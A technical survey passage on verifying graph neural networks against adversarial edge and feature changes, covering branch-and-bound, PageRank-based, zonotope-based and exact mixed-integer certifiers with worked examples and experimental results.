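The extra work of branch and bound let Zügner and Günnemann certify up to twice as many nodes as a standard linear relaxation did. They tested three budgets on Cora-ML, from one edge deletion to ten deletions with at most five per node. For up to 11% of nodes, changing one edge was enough to change the predicted class.

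A relaxation is hardly needed for a budget of one deletion, because a program can delete each nearby edge in turn and run the network, which takes 100 runs in a neighbourhood with 100 edges. With ten deletions and no local budget, the same neighbourhood has more than 17 trillion possible graphs, so the relaxation is more useful at larger budgets.

Zügner and Günnemann also compared training methods. Adversarial training, which trains on attacked graphs, did not seem to increase the share of certified nodes on Cora-ML, Citeseer or PubMed. Only their robust training method from 2019, which they had designed for feature changes, helped consistently. They did not train on the new edge bound, and concluded that edge robustness needed new training schemes.

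### PageRank in place of message passing

Bojchevski and Günnemann had published an edge certificate a year earlier for models in which the products of unknowns do not arise. Their main example adapts the PPNP network (personalised propagation of neural predictions). An ordinary neural network first computes class scores H_v for each node from that node's features alone, so an attacker who changes only edges cannot alter H_v. The model then averages these scores over the graph in a single linear step.

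The averaging weights come from personalised PageRank. A random walker starts at the target t. At each step the walker follows a random outgoing edge with probability α, and otherwise jumps back to t. The weight π_t(v) is the share of time that the walker spends at v, and the margin is

m_c = Σ_v π_t(v) · (H_v,y − H_v,c).

An attacker therefore wants to redirect the walk towards nodes whose scores favour the rival class c over class y. This can be modelled as a Markov decision process, a standard model of sequential choice. At each node, the attacker chooses which fragile edges to include, and the reward for visiting node v is H_v,c − H_v,y.

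With local budgets only, policy iteration solves this problem exactly in polynomial time. It computes a value for each node in the current graph, which is the expected total reward the walker collects between arriving there and the next jump. The attacker benefits from adding an edge to a node whose value is above the current average of the neighbours, or deleting an edge to a node whose value is below it. The algorithm picks the most promising changes at each node, up to the local budget, and then recomputes the values.

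The first choice may be wrong, but later rounds correct it. Suppose a node has edges to nodes with values 1 and 3, and an attacker trying to raise the average can either delete one of these edges or add one to a node with value 4. The average is 2. The new node is 2 above it and the lower existing one is only 1 below, so the algorithm adds the edge, and the average rises to about 2.67. The node with value 1 is now further from the average than the node with value 4. If the values stay the same, the algorithm switches to deleting the edge to the node with value 1, which gives an average of 3, the highest possible.

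The best edge changes do not depend on where the random walk starts, so one run for each pair of classes checks every node in the graph. Because the check is exact, any node that is not certified has an adversarial example.

A global budget makes the problem NP-hard. For this case, Bojchevski and Günnemann added one auxiliary node per fragile edge, with an "on" and an "off" setting, and wrote the problem as a linear programme with quadratic constraints for the budget. The reformulation-linearisation technique (RLT) reduces those constraints to a single linear one. In this constraint, each edge change at node i counts as a fraction of a change, equal to how much i is visited divided by an upper limit on that amount. If the limit is twice the actual amount, each change counts as half, so a budget of 10 allows 20 changes at such nodes. The resulting bound is sound but can be loose, as Hojny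 and colleagues also point out.

The method allows edge additions and deletions, and it treats edges as directed. Changing one undirected edge therefore counts as two changes, and the certificate also covers attacks that change only one direction of an edge.

The main result was that policy iteration needed only a few iterations and a few seconds, even with 10,000 fragile edges. Training on the worst-case margin raised the share of certified nodes by around 13% at the budget used in training, with no loss of accuracy on Citeseer.

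The certified shares depend heavily on how the experiments set the local budgets. A node with d_v edges had a budget of d_v − 11 + s, or zero if that was negative, where s was the attack strength. At s = 5, the attacker could not change any edge at a node with six or fewer edges. Most Citeseer nodes are in this group, because the graph has only 4,715 edges for 3,312 nodes. High certified shares at low attack strengths therefore partly reflect the small budgets.

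### Certifying the class of a whole graph

In *Certified Robustness of Graph Convolution Networks for Graph Classification under Topological Attacks* (2020), Jin, Shi and colleagues certified GCNs against an attacker who may add or delete edges within a local and a global budget. The model pools the hidden values of all nodes to classify the graph, so the certifier cannot consider only a small neighbourhood.

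The main certificate is for GCNs with one hidden layer and a simpler normalisation. Each node takes the plain average over itself and its neighbours, so the weight is 1/d_u instead of 1/√(d_u · d_v). On the three-node path, node a gives itself and b a weight of 0.5 each, whether or not the edge b–c exists. Each row of the matrix depends only on the edges of its own node, and the margin becomes a sum with one term per node.

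Jin and colleagues first compute the most harmful way to make 0, 1, 2 or more changes at each node, and then divide the global budget among the nodes by dynamic programming. A greedy method, which chooses one change at a time, could underestimate the damage. For example, suppose one change at the first node lowers the margin by 0.1 and two lower it by 0.6, while at the second node one change lowers it by 0.3 and two by 0.4. With a budget of two changes, the greedy method starts at the second node and reaches a total of 0.4, whereas dynamic programming puts both changes at the first node and reaches 0.6.

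In an undirected graph, the rows depend on each other because u must be a neighbour of v whenever v is a neighbour of u. Jin and colleagues drop this condition and add a penalty for each pair of nodes, equal to a multiplier times the difference between the two rows' entries for that pair. The penalty is zero for every undirected graph, so minimising without the condition still gives a lower bound, whatever the multipliers. The certifier then searches for the multipliers that give the highest bound.

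This works well if the hidden layer has no ReLU. With ReLUs, finding each node's worst changes takes much more computation, so Jin and colleagues instead use a convex envelope, the highest convex function that never exceeds the one it replaces. They relax undecided ReLUs with the triangle's upper line where a large output lowers the margin, and keep the exact ReLU elsewhere. Dividing by the node's degree remains difficult, but for any fixed degree it is division by a constant. The certifier therefore solves a convex problem for each candidate degree and takes the worst result.

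Jin and colleagues tested the certificates on Enzymes, a set of 600 graphs with a median of 32 nodes, and ran their own attack on the same graphs. After robust training, almost every graph was either certified or successfully attacked when the network had no ReLU. With ReLUs, fewer than 20% of graphs were left undecided. They attribute this gap to the approximation of the ReLU, so the edges caused little loss. As in the PageRank experiments, the local budgets protected some nodes completely. At the higher of the two attack strengths, only about 60% of the nodes in each graph had a positive budget.

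Certifying one Enzymes graph against one rival class took about 1 second with ReLUs and 0.37 seconds without them. On a dataset with a median of 284 nodes per graph, the times rose to 28 and 7.3 seconds, because the computation grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes.

### Whether the certificate covers the original network

In *Formal Verification of Graph Convolutional Networks with Uncertain Node Features*, Ladner, Eichelbeck and Althoff (2024) object that the certificates of Bojchevski and Günnemann and of Jin and colleagues replace the standard normalisation and so leave the original network unverified. The objection does not apply to Zügner and Günnemann's 2020 method, which bounds the entries of the standard normalised matrix.

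Bojchevski and Günnemann changed the PageRank matrix to simplify the theoretical analysis. They argued that the new matrix has similar eigenvalues to the original and that the model predicts about as well. Jin and colleagues chose the plain average for simplicity, noting that it is common and makes no significant difference to performance.

These are good reasons for using the modified network, but a certificate for it does not necessarily hold for the standard one. For an undirected graph, the two matrices have the same eigenvalues, but individual predictions can still differ. Suppose that on the three-node path, a and b have scores of −0.9 and 1, and a positive result means class A. With the standard weights, the result at a is 0.5 · (−0.9) + 0.41 · 1, or about −0.04. With plain averaging it is 0.05, so the two networks assign a to different classes. The networks can disagree like this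 at single nodes even if their accuracy over a whole dataset is similar, and each certificate concerns a single node or graph.

The certificates are valid for a model trained and deployed with the modified normalisation. Ladner and colleagues point out that certifying a GCN already trained with the standard weights would also require bounding the error that the replacement introduces, which neither work does. Their own method avoids the replacement by enclosing the standard normalisation in a set.

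## Uncertain edges and features together: matrix polynomial zonotopes

The certificates described so far hold either the edges or the features fixed, so they don't cover combined changes such as the edge deletion and feature flip in the two-node example. Ladner and colleagues let both vary at once. Their certifier keeps the standard normalisation and works for any number of layers and any activation function that acts on each value separately. They posted a preprint in April 2024 and published an extended version in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in April 2025.

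Like the interval certifier, this method propagates an enclosing set forward through the network, one layer at a time. It uses matrix polynomial zonotopes, which, unlike intervals, can represent products of unknown quantities exactly.

### Zonotopes and polynomial zonotopes

A zonotope is the set of all points

c + α₁g₁ + α₂g₂ + … + α_h g_h,

where each α can take any value from −1 to 1. The vector c is the centre, the vectors g are called generators, and the numbers α are called factors (the ε terms in the earlier picture in the plane). Zonotopes handle linear steps exactly, but multiplying two uncertain quantities gives products of factors, which a zonotope cannot express.

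Suppose an edge may or may not exist, and let its weight w be anything from 0 to 1, so that w = 0.5 + 0.5α. Then

w(1 − w) = (0.5 + 0.5α)(0.5 − 0.5α) = 0.25 − 0.25α².

The product is 0 when w is 0 or 1, and it peaks at 0.25 when w is 0.5. Interval arithmetic multiplies two ranges from 0 to 1 and returns 0 to 1. A zonotope cannot represent α², so it replaces the square, which lies between 0 and 1, with 0.5 + 0.5β, where β is a new factor. The product becomes 0.125 − 0.125β. Its range is correct, but β is independent of w, so the zonotope contains the impossible point where w = 1 and the product is 0.25.

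A polynomial zonotope keeps the α². Each of its generators may have a product of powers of factors in front of it:

c + Σ_i (α₁^E₁ᵢ · α₂^E₂ᵢ · … · α_p^E_pᵢ) g_i,

where the exponents E are whole numbers. Plotted against w, the product w(1 − w) traces an arch from (0, 0) to (1, 0). The arch is not convex, since the point halfway between its two ends does not lie on it, so no zonotope or polyhedron can match it. A polynomial zonotope matches it exactly.

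Ladner and colleagues use a version that Kochdumper and Althoff (2019) developed in *Sparse Polynomial Zonotopes* to compute which states a physical system can reach. It gives every factor an identification number, so a program can recognise the same α in two different sets. Adding w and 1 − w then gives exactly 1 instead of a range from 0 to 2. It also stores only the terms that occur. An older format stored every possible combination of factors up to a chosen degree, and needed more than 30 million generators for a set that the new format describes with one.

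Multiplying out the brackets gives the exact product of two polynomial zonotopes but produces many terms. If one set has h₁ generators and the other has h₂, the product has up to h₁h₂ + h₁ + h₂ generators. Multiplying ordinary zonotopes requires a linear approximation, as *Learning from Uncertain Data* (2024) notes for matrix products.

A GCN layer multiplies matrices, so Ladner and colleagues use matrices for the centre and the generators. They call the result a matrix polynomial zonotope.

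### Enclosing the normalised adjacency matrix

The certifier gives every fixed edge the weight 1 and every fragile edge a weight from 0 to 1 with its own factor. On the path a–b–c from the previous section, let b–c be fragile, with weight 0.5 + 0.5α. Setting α = 1 gives the graph with the edge, and α = −1 the graph without it. Degrees are sums of weights, self-loops included, so they follow exactly:

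d_a = 2, d_b = 2.5 + 0.5α, d_c = 1.5 + 0.5α.

Next, the certifier needs 1/√d for each node. This function is not a polynomial, so it has to be approximated by one, plus an error term. Take d_b, which lies between 2 and 3. The curve runs from 1/√2 ≈ 0.7071 to 1/√3 ≈ 0.5774, and the straight line through these two points has slope −0.1298. In between, the curve sags below the line. The gap is widest where the curve has the same slope as the line, which for a slope a happens at

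d = (1/(2|a|))^(2/3) ≈ 2.458.

There the line is at 0.6477 and the curve at 0.6379, a gap of 0.0098. Moving the line down by half the gap gives

1/√d = 0.9617 − 0.1298d ± 0.0049 for every d from 2 to 3.

Ladner and colleagues fit their line by regression, which gives slightly different coefficients, and find the largest error in the same way. In terms of the factors, the enclosure for node b is

1/√d_b = 0.6373 − 0.0649α + 0.0049β,

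where β is a new factor for the error. An interval would record only that the value lies between 0.5774 and 0.7071. The enclosure also records that the low values belong to the graph with the edge.

The same calculation for d_c, which lies between 1 and 2, gives an error of 0.0189, almost four times as large, because the curve bends more at small degrees. A higher-degree polynomial reduces the error but has more terms. In one of Ladner and colleagues' examples, the error falls from 0.024 with a line to 0.006 with a quadratic and 0.001 with a cubic.

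The weight between two nodes is the edge weight times a factor of 1/√d for each node, and the certifier multiplies these sets exactly. The table compares the results on the path with those from interval arithmetic. Setting α to −1 and to 1 in the enclosure gives the two real graphs.

| Weight in Â | True value without b–c | Enclosure | True value with b–c | Enclosure | Interval arithmetic, both graphs |
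|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| between a and b | 0.5 | 0.493 to 0.5 | 0.408 | 0.401 to 0.408 | 0.408 to 0.5 |
| b on itself | 0.5 | 0.486 to 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.322 to 0.333 | 0.333 to 0.5 |
| between b and c | 0 | 0 | 0.408 | 0.380 to 0.408 | 0 to 0.707 |
| c on itself | 1 | 0.926 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.448 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 |

For the fragile edge itself, interval arithmetic allows a weight of 0.707 because it combines the edge's full weight with the degrees its two endpoints would have without the edge.

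### Through the layers

The neighbour sum multiplies this uncertain matrix by the node features, which may be uncertain too. Suppose that a has a single feature, 1 + 0.1γ. Leaving out the small error term, its contribution to the sum at b is

(0.4506 − 0.0459α)(1 + 0.1γ) = 0.4506 − 0.0459α + 0.0451γ − 0.0046αγ.

The last term makes the effect of the feature change depend on the edge b–c. The full change in the feature moves the sum at b by about 0.050 if the edge is missing and by about 0.041 if it is present. Later layers reuse the same α, which avoids the error of the layer-by-layer bound in the previous section.

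Activation functions again need an approximation. Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues (2022) had worked out the procedure for ordinary networks in *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes*. For each unit, the certifier computes a range for the input, fits a polynomial to the activation function over that range, and bounds the largest error. It then evaluates the polynomial on the set and adds the error bound as a new term. For a ReLU with inputs from −1 to 1, their quadratic is (z + 1)²/4, which is never below the true output and at most 0.25 above it. The usual zonotope enclosure is a band 0.5 high, so the quadratic halves the uncertainty. The advantage shrinks when the range lies mostly on one side of zero.

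| Step | Precision |
|---|---|
| weights from 0 to 1 for fragile edges | includes every real graph, and others |
| self-loops and degrees | exact |
| 1/√d | approximate |
| products that form Â, and the neighbour sum | exact |
| weight matrix and bias | exact |
| activation function | approximate |
| summing all nodes to classify a graph | exact |

Ladner and colleagues illustrate the procedure on a triangle of nodes 1, 2 and 3 with a fragile edge between 1 and 3 and two layers without activation functions. The features of node 1 may vary by 0.1. This uncertainty reaches node 3 in the first layer if the edge is present, and through node 2 in the second layer if it is absent. The final enclosure fits closely around both cases, while the intervals were so wide that plotting them would have made everything else barely visible.

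### What the computation costs

Checking h fragile edges one graph at a time takes 2^h runs. The set-based certifier needs a single run, but its sets grow. The matrix Â is a product of three uncertain matrices, so it can have on the order of h³ generators, and each neighbour sum multiplies the size of the current set by that number. After κ message-passing steps (layers with a neighbour sum), the number of generators is at most on the order of

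h^(3κ) · (h_x + N · c),

for h_x generators in the input features, N nodes and at most c hidden values per node. Layers after the graph has been pooled add a smaller term. For a fixed depth this is polynomial in the number of fragile edges, but it is exponential in the depth. Ladner and colleagues consider this acceptable because GCNs are usually shallow: with many layers, the vectors of different nodes become too similar to be useful.

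Doubling the number of fragile edges multiplies the polynomial bound by 64 in a network with two message-passing steps and by 512 in one with three. Ignoring constants, h⁶ drops below 2^h only at 30 fragile edges, and h⁹ only at 52. The measured times are much shorter than this comparison suggests, probably because many terms have the same powers and merge, and because the certifier limits the size of its sets.

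It does so by order reduction. The order of a set is its number of generators divided by its dimension. When the order grows too large, the certifier encloses the smallest generators in a simple shape such as a box. The result stays sound, but values that shared one of these generators are no longer linked through it.

For node classification, the certifier also cuts the graph down to the target's neighbourhood and keeps fewer nodes after each layer, as the dual method does. This selection introduces no approximation. With κ steps, the certifier has to start with all nodes within κ + 1 edges of the target, one edge more than for feature changes, because an edge just outside the usual neighbourhood still affects the degree of a node inside it.

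The polynomial bound applies to constructing the output set, but the certifier must still show that every margin in that set is positive. *On the Difficulty of Intersection Checking with Polynomial Zonotopes* (2023) proves that checking such a set against even one linear inequality is NP-hard, so a fast check has to approximate. For example, suppose the margin is 0.5 + α + α². Its true minimum is 0.25, at α = −0.5, but bounding each term separately gives 0.5 − 1 + 0 = −0.5, and the proof fails.

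### Experiments on proteins and citations

Ladner and colleagues implemented the method in CORA, a MATLAB toolbox unrelated to the citation network of the same name, and ran it on a laptop processor. Their networks had 64 hidden units per node, tanh activation and, unless stated otherwise, three message-passing steps.

| Dataset | Task | Graphs | Nodes per graph | Edges per graph | Features per node | Classes | Feature change |
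|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enzymes | classify graphs | 600 | 11 to 66 | 34 to 186 | 21 | 6 | ±0.001 |
| Proteins | classify graphs | 1,113 | 4 to 238 | 10 to 869 | 4 | 2 | ±0.001 |
| Cora | classify nodes | 1 | 2,708 | 10,556 | 1,433 | 7 | none |

On the two protein datasets, every normalised feature of every node could move by 0.001 at the same time. This is a small change, but counterexamples to robustness were easy to find for larger ones. Ladner and colleagues left Cora's features fixed because they are binary, so the experiments test changes to edges and features together only for continuous features. Combining fragile edges with a budget of word flips, as in the two-node example, remains untested.

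The fragile edges made up 0%, 0.1%, 0.5%, 1% or 5% of all edges. All were existing edges outside a spanning tree (a set of edges just large enough to connect the graph), so the tests cover only deletions that leave the graph connected, although the method also allows additions. These percentages amount to few edges. Even in the largest Proteins graph, 0.1% is less than one edge, and in the largest Enzymes graph, 5% is about nine.

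Each setting used 50 sampled graphs or nodes. The certifier verified more cases on Proteins than on Enzymes, even though Proteins has larger graphs. In the preprint, Ladner and colleagues suggested this was because small graphs have low degrees, where the line fits 1/√d poorly. In the published version, they instead attribute the difference to the networks, which seem to be more robust when trained on larger graphs. Enzymes also has six classes, so the certifier has to bound five margins per graph, compared with one for Proteins.

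Enumeration runs the certifier separately on every possible graph. With nine fragile edges, which allow 512 graphs, the single run took 96% less time than enumeration, or about as long as checking 20 graphs individually.

Ladner and colleagues also measured how much approximating 1/√d enlarges the output set. They computed the set with and without the error terms for ten networks of different depths on Enzymes, then compared the volumes, scaled to a single output dimension.

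| Message-passing steps | Relative size of the output set | Verified | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.03 | 92% | 3 s |
| 2 | 1.06 | 94% | 16 s |
| 3 | 1.13 | 90% | 53 s |
| 4 | 1.14 | 90% | 116 s |
| 5 | 1.22 | 74% | 185 s |
| 6 | 1.28 | 82% | 180 s |
| 7 | 1.55 | 64% | 276 s |
| 8 | 1.86 | 72% | 259 s |
| 9 | 2.10 | 58% | 349 s |
| 10 | 2.06 | 54% | 399 s |

They call the overall effect modest and consider other factors, such as the uncertain features, more important. That is fair for the usual two or three layers, where the set grows by 6% to 13% per dimension. But at ten steps it doubles in each of six dimensions, and its volume becomes more than 70 times as large. Computation time grows far more slowly than the theoretical bound, most likely because of order reduction.

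Order reduction itself reduced precision only slightly on Enzymes. Using boxes to cut the output sets to two generators per dimension enlarged the sets by only 0.1%. On Cora, with three steps and 1.5 generators per dimension, boxes doubled the size per dimension, while boxes rotated to fit the data (by principal component analysis) caused no measurable growth. These limits are much stricter than a verifier would normally use.

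Cora is so densely connected that the certifier had to start with about half of the graph on average. Discarding nodes along the way made it seven times faster and let it handle neighbourhoods two to three times as large. Ladner and colleagues report high verification rates for two and three steps. They did not compare their method with the earlier edge certificates on any dataset.

### Edges that half exist

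If edges are either present or absent, no attacker can produce a graph with an edge weight strictly between 0 and 1. In the example with nodes i and j from the previous section, such a graph lowered the margin from 0.1 to 0.0375. If the constant in the margin were 0.05 instead of 0.1, both real graphs would still have a positive margin of 0.05, but the graph with the fractional edge would have a margin of −0.0125. A sound analysis of all weights from 0 to 1 has to include that graph, so it could not prove the prediction robust even with better polynomials or more generators.

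Fixing the values of the edges' factors can avoid this. Substituting −1 or 1 for an edge's factor in the final set gives an enclosure for the graph without or with that edge, provided order reduction has not removed the factor. Ladner and colleagues do this in their plots to show how tight the enclosure is. A certifier could use it to check only real graphs without running the network again, but covering all combinations of h edges would take 2^h substitutions. As a compromise, it could substitute for a few important edges and leave the others fractional.

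In some applications, edges can actually have intermediate weights. For example, an edge in a weighted graph may carry a measured quantity known only approximately. The method applies to this case without modification.

### A list of edges in place of a budget

The certificate covers every subset of the fragile edges. In the preprint, Ladner and colleagues called the set of fragile edges the attacker's "budget", but it limits only which edges can change, not how many. Their motivating case is an attacker who controls part of a power grid and can destroy certain connections, perhaps all of them. The model is too pessimistic for a citation network, where an attacker might forge or remove any two links out of many. With 20 fragile edges, it allows more than a million graphs, while a limit of two changes allows 211.

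In the published version, Ladner and colleagues point out that the edges need not vary independently. If one edge has weight 0.5 − 0.5α and another 0.5 + 0.5α, then α = −1 selects the first and α = 1 the second, so exactly one of them is present in any real graph. They write that budgets could be modelled similarly without changing the rest of the algorithm, but all their experiments use independent edges.

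It is unclear how compact such a model could be. A budget on the total change in edge weights defines a polytope. Kochdumper and Althoff proved that polynomial zonotopes can represent any bounded polytope, but their construction starts from a list of the polytope's corners. Here the corners are exactly the graphs that the budget allows, so the construction would still require enumerating them. Interval bounds can account for a budget with less computation by sorting the possible changes at each node, as *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing* does.

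## Exact verifiers built on interval bounds: SCIP-MPNN, GNNev and Roblight

Most of the certifiers described so far leave some predictions undecided. When an exact verifier's bounds cannot decide a prediction, it picks an uncertain edge and considers the graphs with that edge and the graphs without it separately. It splits again wherever the bounds are still inconclusive. Once a case has no uncertain edges left, running the network gives the answer for that case.

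Three exact verifiers use interval bounds to check robustness to edge changes. Hojny and colleagues built SCIP-MPNN in 2024. In 2025, Minghao Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska presented GNNev in *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving*. The same year, Lu, Tan and Benedikt presented Roblight in *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing*.

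All three verify GraphSAGE networks, in which a layer computes

new vector of v = ReLU(W₁ · (vector of v) + W₂ · (aggregate of the neighbours' vectors) + b).

The aggregate is the sum, mean or maximum of each entry over the neighbours. With sum aggregation, deleting an edge removes one term and leaves the others unchanged. The tools do not model the degree-dependent weights of the standard GCN, so their results do not apply to it.

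A small example shows how splitting makes up for loose bounds. Node t has feature 0, node a has feature 1, and the only edge, from a to t, is fragile. Let e be 1 if the edge exists and 0 otherwise. The first layer has two hidden units, one for the sum of the neighbours' features and one for the node's own feature. The first unit equals e at t, and the second equals 1 at a. In the second layer, t's score for class A is its first unit plus 0.5, or e + 0.5. Its score for class B is the sum of its neighbours' second units, which is e. The margin is therefore 0.5 with or without the edge.

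Interval bounds put the score of A between 0.5 and 1.5 and the score of B between 0 and 1, so the margin could apparently fall to −0.5. Splitting on whether the edge is present removes this error, because the scores are 1.5 and 1 with the edge and 0.5 and 0 without it, which gives a margin of 0.5 in both cases.

On real graphs, the intervals can be much looser. Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska measured them in a three-layer network with sum aggregation on Cora. When the attacker could delete a single edge, the range of a first-layer value was 0.58 wide on average, but the range of a class score was 92 wide. Such bounds will seldom certify a prediction by themselves, but they get tighter with every edge the search fixes.

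### How hard an exact answer can be

With h fragile edges, splitting can produce up to 2^h graphs. Lu, Tan and Benedikt proved that finding an attack is NP-complete, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time for every graph unless P equals NP. Their proof uses subset-sum, the problem of deciding whether some numbers from a list add up to a given target.

The subset-sum problem with numbers 3, 5 and 6 and target 8 can be turned into an attack on a graph neural network. Node v gets four neighbours with features 3, 5, 6 and −8. A two-layer network adds up the neighbours' features to get S, then gives class 1 a score of 0.5 and class 2 a score of |S|, which needs only two hidden units because |S| = ReLU(S) + ReLU(−S). At first S is 6, so the network predicts class 2. S is always a whole number, so class 1 can win only if S is 0. The attacker may delete up to three of the four edges. Since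 3 and 5 add up to 8, deleting the edge from the node with feature 6 leaves 3 + 5 − 8 = 0, and the attack succeeds. In general, an attack exists exactly when the subset-sum problem has a solution.

For sum and mean aggregation, the same network works for every list of numbers, so the difficulty comes from the graph alone. For max aggregation, the proof needs a different network for each list.

The problem is decidable because a budget allows only finitely many graphs. Sälzer and Lange (2022) showed in *Fundamental Limits in Formal Verification of Message-Passing Neural Networks* that it can become undecidable when a property has to hold for graphs of every size. For graph classifiers, no algorithm can then always determine whether some graph produces a given output.

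Their proof relies on Post's correspondence problem, a word puzzle that no algorithm can solve in general. Given pairs of words such as (aab, aa), (b, abb) and (ba, bb), the goal is to find a sequence of pairs whose first words, joined together, spell the same as the second words. The sequence 1, 3, 1, 2 solves this example because the first words and the second words both spell aabbaaabb. Sälzer and Lange encode a solution as a graph with a node for each letter, and build a network that outputs 0 for some graph exactly when the puzzle has a solution. Solutions can be arbitrarily long, so the verifier would have to consider arbitrarily large graphs.

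For node classifiers, they proved that verification is decidable if the number of neighbours per node is limited. A network with k layers cannot distinguish a node's surroundings from a tree of depth k, and the limit on neighbours means only finitely many tree shapes are possible. For each shape, the network reduces to an ordinary neural network, which existing methods can verify exactly. The negative result does not apply to certificates with edge budgets, because the budget also limits the size of the graphs.

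### SCIP-MPNN: edges as whole-number variables

SCIP-MPNN writes the search for the worst-case margin as a mixed-integer programme, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each fragile edge gets a variable A that is 1 if the edge exists and 0 otherwise. The message along the edge is m = A · x, where x is a value at the neighbour. If x lies between r and s, four linear inequalities can replace this product:

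r · A ≤ m ≤ s · A and x − s(1 − A) ≤ m ≤ x − r(1 − A).

The first pair forces m to be 0 when A = 0, and the second forces m to equal x when A = 1. The encoding is therefore exact, and the programme contains no products of unknowns, unlike the bilinear programme for GCNs from 2020. Each undecided ReLU gets a similar variable for whether it is on or off.

The solver first allows fractions in place of whole numbers, which turns the problem into a linear programme. For a single ReLU, the constraints then describe exactly the triangle from the dual method. If the linear programme does not prove robustness, the solver uses branch and bound, as the bilinear method does, but each split fixes a variable at 0 in one branch and at 1 in the other. The search can therefore also end by finding a real graph with a negative margin.

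The bounds r and s affect how tightly the linear programmes constrain m, but not the final answer. Suppose x is 1 and the solver tries A = 0.5. With bounds of −9 and 9 on x, m can be anything from −3.5 to 4.5, but with bounds of 0 and 2, it must lie between 0 and 1. Tighter bounds can therefore let the solver settle a branch that would otherwise need more splits.

### Counting the budget in the aggregate

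Bounds on an aggregate are needlessly wide if they allow for changes to every fragile edge when the attacker's budget permits fewer. Hojny and colleagues included the budget in the bounds for sum aggregation, and Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska did the same for max and mean. The GNNev paper illustrates its rules with a node that has three neighbours and two possible new ones, where the attacker can make one change.

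| Neighbour | Edge | Range of its value |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | present, fixed | 0 to 1 |
| x₂ | present, fragile | 2 to 3 |
| x₃ | present, fragile | 3 to 5 |
| x₄ | absent, fragile | −3 to 4 |
| x₅ | absent, fragile | −2 to 2 |

For the sum, the calculation starts by adding the lower bounds of the present neighbours, 0 + 2 + 3 = 5. It then computes how much each change would lower this total and applies the most harmful changes the local budget permits. Either deleting x₃ or adding x₄ lowers the total by 3, so the lower bound is 2.

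Adding neighbours cannot lower the maximum, so an attacker who wants a low value does best to delete the neighbour with the largest lower bound, x₃. The maximum is then at least 2.

For the mean, each change also alters the divisor, which is the number of neighbours. GNNev therefore handles each pair of deletion and addition counts separately. For a given pair, the divisor is constant, so sorting finds the worst choice of neighbours. Here the worst change is to add x₄, which gives (0 + 2 + 3 − 3)/4 = 0.5, whereas deleting x₃ would give (0 + 2)/2 = 1.

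| Aggregate | Bounds without the budget | Bounds with one change |
|---|---|---|
| sum | −5 to 15 | 2 to 13 |
| max | −3 to 5 | 2 to 5 |
| mean | −1.67 to 3.33 | 0.5 to 3.25 |

Part of the improvement for max is independent of the budget. The fixed neighbour x₁ is never below 0, so the maximum could not reach −3 even if the attacker changed every fragile edge.

Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska proved that their bounds for max and mean are the tightest possible for a single aggregation with given input ranges. However, the budget can still be reused at every node in every layer, as in the interval certifier from 2020.

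SCIP-MPNN can also update its bounds during the search. If a branch has deleted one edge, less of the budget remains for the others. In an example by Hojny and colleagues, a value ranges from −9 to 9 without the budget and from −4 to 9 with it. After the search has fixed four edges, the range narrows to −1 to 4.

### What tighter bounds gained for SCIP-MPNN

Hojny and colleagues tested graph classifiers with three message-passing layers on Enzymes and on MUTAG, a set of 188 molecules. The attacker could add and delete edges. With the open-source solver SCIP, budget-aware bounds reduced the average time per case from 606 to 231 seconds on Enzymes and from 680 to 196 seconds on MUTAG. SCIP also solved 266 more cases within the two-hour limit.

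These figures are for the smallest local budgets in the study. A node's budget was its number of neighbours minus the largest number of neighbours of any node in the graph, plus 2. An edge could therefore be added or removed only if both its ends had the most neighbours or one fewer. With two more changes allowed per node, SCIP solved 68% of the Enzymes cases with budget-aware bounds and 51% without them.

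Tightening the bounds further helped little. Updating them during the search left the average solving times about the same, although it reduced them from 336 to 238 seconds on the 44 robust MUTAG cases. For these cases, Hojny and colleagues also computed bounds by solving two linear programmes per variable. This took 6,045 seconds per case and reduced the subsequent solving time from 336 to 332 seconds.

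With the commercial solver Gurobi, budget-aware bounds even slowed verification on MUTAG, from 35 to 60 seconds on average. Most of these cases were not robust, and for those the solver only has to find one attack, which good bounds do little to help.

For node classification, the networks had two layers and the attacker could delete up to ten edges, with at most five at any node. SCIP solved every case on Cora and Citeseer, in 0.1 seconds or less on average, and the budget-aware bounds did not make it faster.

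SCIP-MPNN compares the predicted class with only one other class, the next one in the dataset's numbering. A prediction that passes this check can still change to any of the remaining classes. Lu, Tan and Benedikt later measured robustness both ways for four-layer networks on Cora, which has seven classes. They found that 84% of cases were robust against one other class, but only 63% were robust against all six.

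The experiments also showed that an exact method depends on its solver being correct. Gurobi declared several problems to have no solution although SCIP had found one. In a verifier such as GNNev, which treats "no solution" as a proof of robustness, this error would produce a false proof. Gurobi's developers fixed the bug, and Hojny and colleagues excluded all cases where the solvers' results were inconsistent.

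### GNNev: adding layers backwards

GNNev uses Gurobi to check all rival classes together, searching for an allowed change that gives any of them a score at least as high as the predicted class's. If no such change exists, the prediction is robust.

A three-layer network may involve hundreds of nodes around the target, but its last layer uses only the target and its direct neighbours. GNNev therefore encodes the last layer first, using only interval bounds for the values entering it. If this smaller problem has no solution, neither does the full one, because adding constraints can only remove solutions. If it does have a solution, GNNev adds the constraints for the layer before and solves again, stopping when there is no solution or the encoding includes every layer.

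In terms of abstract interpretation, GNNev starts with an abstraction layer close to the output and moves it towards the input until it finds a proof or no abstraction remains. Gurobi reuses information from earlier rounds. This incremental approach reduced average times on Cora and Citeseer by 4% to 24%, depending on the aggregation, compared with encoding the whole network at once. The gain is smaller in principle for graph classification, because every layer involves all the nodes.

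Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska compared GNNev with the Gurobi version of SCIP-MPNN on three-layer networks with sum aggregation. They allowed only deletions, adapted GNNev to check a single rival class, and set a limit of 300 seconds per node.

| Dataset | Deletions allowed | GNNev: average time | GNNev: nodes solved | SCIP-MPNN: average time | SCIP-MPNN: nodes solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 1 | 5.06 s | 2,708 | 13.84 s | 2,708 |
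| Cora | 10 | 8.10 s | 2,708 | 13.87 s | 2,706 |
| Citeseer | 1 | 6.14 s | 3,312 | 9.59 s | 3,308 |
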